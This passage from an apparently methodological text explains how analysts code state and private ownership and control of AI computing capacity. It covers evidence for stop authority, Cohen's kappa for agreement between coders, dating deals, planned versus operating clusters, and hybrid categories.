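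Multiplication is better justified here than it was for the earlier scores of a rated order, because 0.7 is a probability and 0.5 is a fraction of the machines. The scores for speed and scope were points on an arbitrary scale.

Better evidence for the inputs would come from use or testing. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose a strict standard for anyone who claims to be able to stop an AI system. Claimants should give a named person, a date and a number that somebody else can measure. They should also point to a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or admit that they have no such example. The paper calls a stop authority without such evidence "a claim, not a fact".

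By this standard, the power to deny in Anthropic's column is the best-supported power in the sheet because the Commerce Department has used it, whereas the power to direct OpenAI has only been claimed.

An unused power can still affect what companies do. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that bank supervisors use letters and warnings far more often than their strongest powers, and that a warning works only if the bank believes an order could follow. But they also report that the Swiss supervisor raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years without using its strongest power, and the bank collapsed in 2023. An analyst should therefore code an untested power as uncertain, because assigning it either zero or full value would be a guess.

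A drill would give better evidence for the third input than a guess of 0.5. A government could have its own operators run a laboratory's existing model for a day without help from the laboratory's staff, and measure how much of the normal service they provided. This would show less about a hostile takeover, in which staff might leave or withhold passwords, and nothing about whether the government could train the next model.

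The second input, the chance that a new order would stand, also needs a date. If Congress let the power to issue rated orders lapse on 11 December 2026 and no other statute applied, that chance would fall close to zero, and so would the total.

### Comparing two coders

A coding sheet is reliable only if different people fill it in the same way. To check this, two coders usually classify the same cases from the same documents without seeing each other's answers. For example, each might sort the same 20 companies into "state" and "private".

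| | Second coder: state | Second coder: private | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: state | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| First coder: private | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 8 | 12 | 20 |

They agree on 16 of the 20 companies, or 80%. However, they would agree on some companies even if they guessed. *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. Each coder chose "state" for 40% of the companies and "private" for 60%. Two people who guessed at those rates would agree on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52, or 52%, of them. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

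(0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.28 ÷ 0.48 = 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In 1977 the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch called values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", though they admitted that their dividing lines were arbitrary. For a sheet like this one, 0.58 would be a reason to discuss the four disagreements and rewrite whichever instruction caused them. The coders should publish the kappa from before that discussion, because they will agree more afterwards.

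The correction for chance agreement matters most when one category is rare. Suppose two coders each classify one company out of 20 as state-controlled, but choose different companies. They agree on 90% of the companies, because both classify the other 18 as private, but they don't agree on any state-controlled company. Guessing at the same rates would produce 90.5% agreement on average, so kappa is slightly below zero.

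Kappa gives every case the same weight, although a disagreement about the 40-unit laboratory changes the total ten times as much as one about the 4-unit machine. It is also unsuitable for percentages such as a look-through share, where it is better to report the difference between the two coders' entries. A high kappa does not show that the coders are right, because they would agree perfectly on 9.9% if both relied on Intel's announcement.

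Calculating kappa separately for each categorical column is useful because a single kappa for the whole sheet would hide which columns coders disagree on. Coders will probably agree on whether a government has a board seat, which they can look up in a charter, but they may agree much less on whether it has the power to direct a company.

### Dates, announcements and ranges

The state's share of a facility can change without any action by the state. According to Intel's June report, the company bought back the investment firm Apollo's 49% stake in its newest Irish factory business on 8 April 2026. This raised the US government's look-through share of that factory from about 2.9% to 5.6%. An entry without a date could therefore understate the share by about half.

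A deal can also have several dates. The Intel agreement is dated 22 August 2025, and the parties planned to complete it on 26 August. Intel (2025) then reported an amendment to the original grant agreement, signed on 27 August. For ownership, the relevant date is when the company issues the shares. A few days make little difference to an annual table of shareholdings, but a table that recorded only the position at the end of each year would miss short-lived powers such as the export controls on Anthropic's models, which lasted 18 days.

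Announced and completed deals should go in separate tables. Epoch AI marks unfinished clusters as "Planned" and lets readers hide them. It counts a cluster as existing only when it believes more than 80% of the chips are available for use. Its separate certainty field records how likely it is that a cluster exists in roughly the form described. Both fields are needed because a government may have signed a contract for a machine that is not yet running, and journalists may have reported a running machine whose size nobody can confirm.

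Counting announced machines can change the results substantially, even though those machines might never be built. Suppose the 100-unit example also included a planned 60-unit machine that the state was due to half own. The state's share would rise from 60% to 75% under the 10% threshold (120 of 160 units), and from 16% to about 29% under proportional ownership. Under majority ownership, it would fall from 8% to 5%, because a half stake is not a majority.

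Analysts should report a range where the evidence is incomplete. If nobody knows who owns the 4-unit machine, the state's proportional total is between 14 and 18. A published contract could eliminate this range by showing who owns the machine.

The gap between 8 and 60, by contrast, exists because majority ownership and a 10% threshold measure different things. All the facts in that example are known, so more research would not narrow the gap. The midpoint of 34 has no meaning because it averages two different measures. It is clearer to report that the state owns 8 units outright, has a stake of at least 10% in the holders of 60, can appoint directors or veto decisions at the holders of 28, and could legally stop all 100 from serving certain users.

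### Hybrid category or forced assignment

Many readers will still want a single label for each company. An analyst can classify every company as either state or private, as national accounts do, or add a third category for hybrids, as Epoch AI does.

Forced assignment makes the columns add up to 100, lets other researchers repeat the exercise, and requires the analyst to say which facts decide a case. It also suits models of competition between states and firms that take exactly two numbers as input. The main drawback is that a tiny change in a shareholding can move a large company from one column to the other, as happened above when the passive stake fell from 10% to 9.9%.

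A hybrid category makes it obvious to readers that some cases are doubtful, but it can become so large that it is useless. Its size in the 100-unit example depends on who qualifies:

| Rule for a hybrid | State | Hybrid | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed ownership of the machine itself, or over 25% public funding | 8 | 4 | 88 |
| Any state shareholding or special right | 8 | 52 | 40 |
| Any state shareholding, special right or public money | 8 | 92 | 0 |

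The first row applies the rule in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which is based on who owns the machine and who funded it. A golden share in the company that owns the machine does not count. The rule in the last row is so broad that a laboratory with a few defence contracts gets the same label as a machine that the state half owns.

A broad hybrid category can also exaggerate change over time. If the state bought 1% of the 40-unit laboratory, the private figure in the second row would fall from 40 to zero, although the state's proportional total would rise by only 0.4.

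*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) avoids the choice by listing each country's scientific supercomputers, private clusters and cloud regions in separate columns. This is a sensible way to describe what a country has, but the columns classify by both machine type and owner. Lux is a scientific supercomputer that companies largely paid for, so it could go in either of the first two columns.

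The best solution is probably a hybrid category limited to cases where the criteria being compared give different results. Suppose the analyst compares majority ownership with board and veto rights. The state laboratory counts as state under both criteria, and the firm with the passive stake and the laboratory with defence work count as private under both. The firm with the golden share is private by ownership but not by control, and control of the half-owned machine is shared, so these two are hybrids. The totals are then 8 units for the state, 24 hybrid and 68 private.

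Under this rule, the size of the hybrid category shows how much of the total depends on which criterion the analyst chooses. If the analyst adds the 10% threshold to the comparison, the firm with the passive stake also becomes a hybrid and the category grows from 24 to 52. The analyst should publish the coding sheet with the table, so that readers who disagree with a label can see the shares, rights and payments behind it and reclassify the case themselves.
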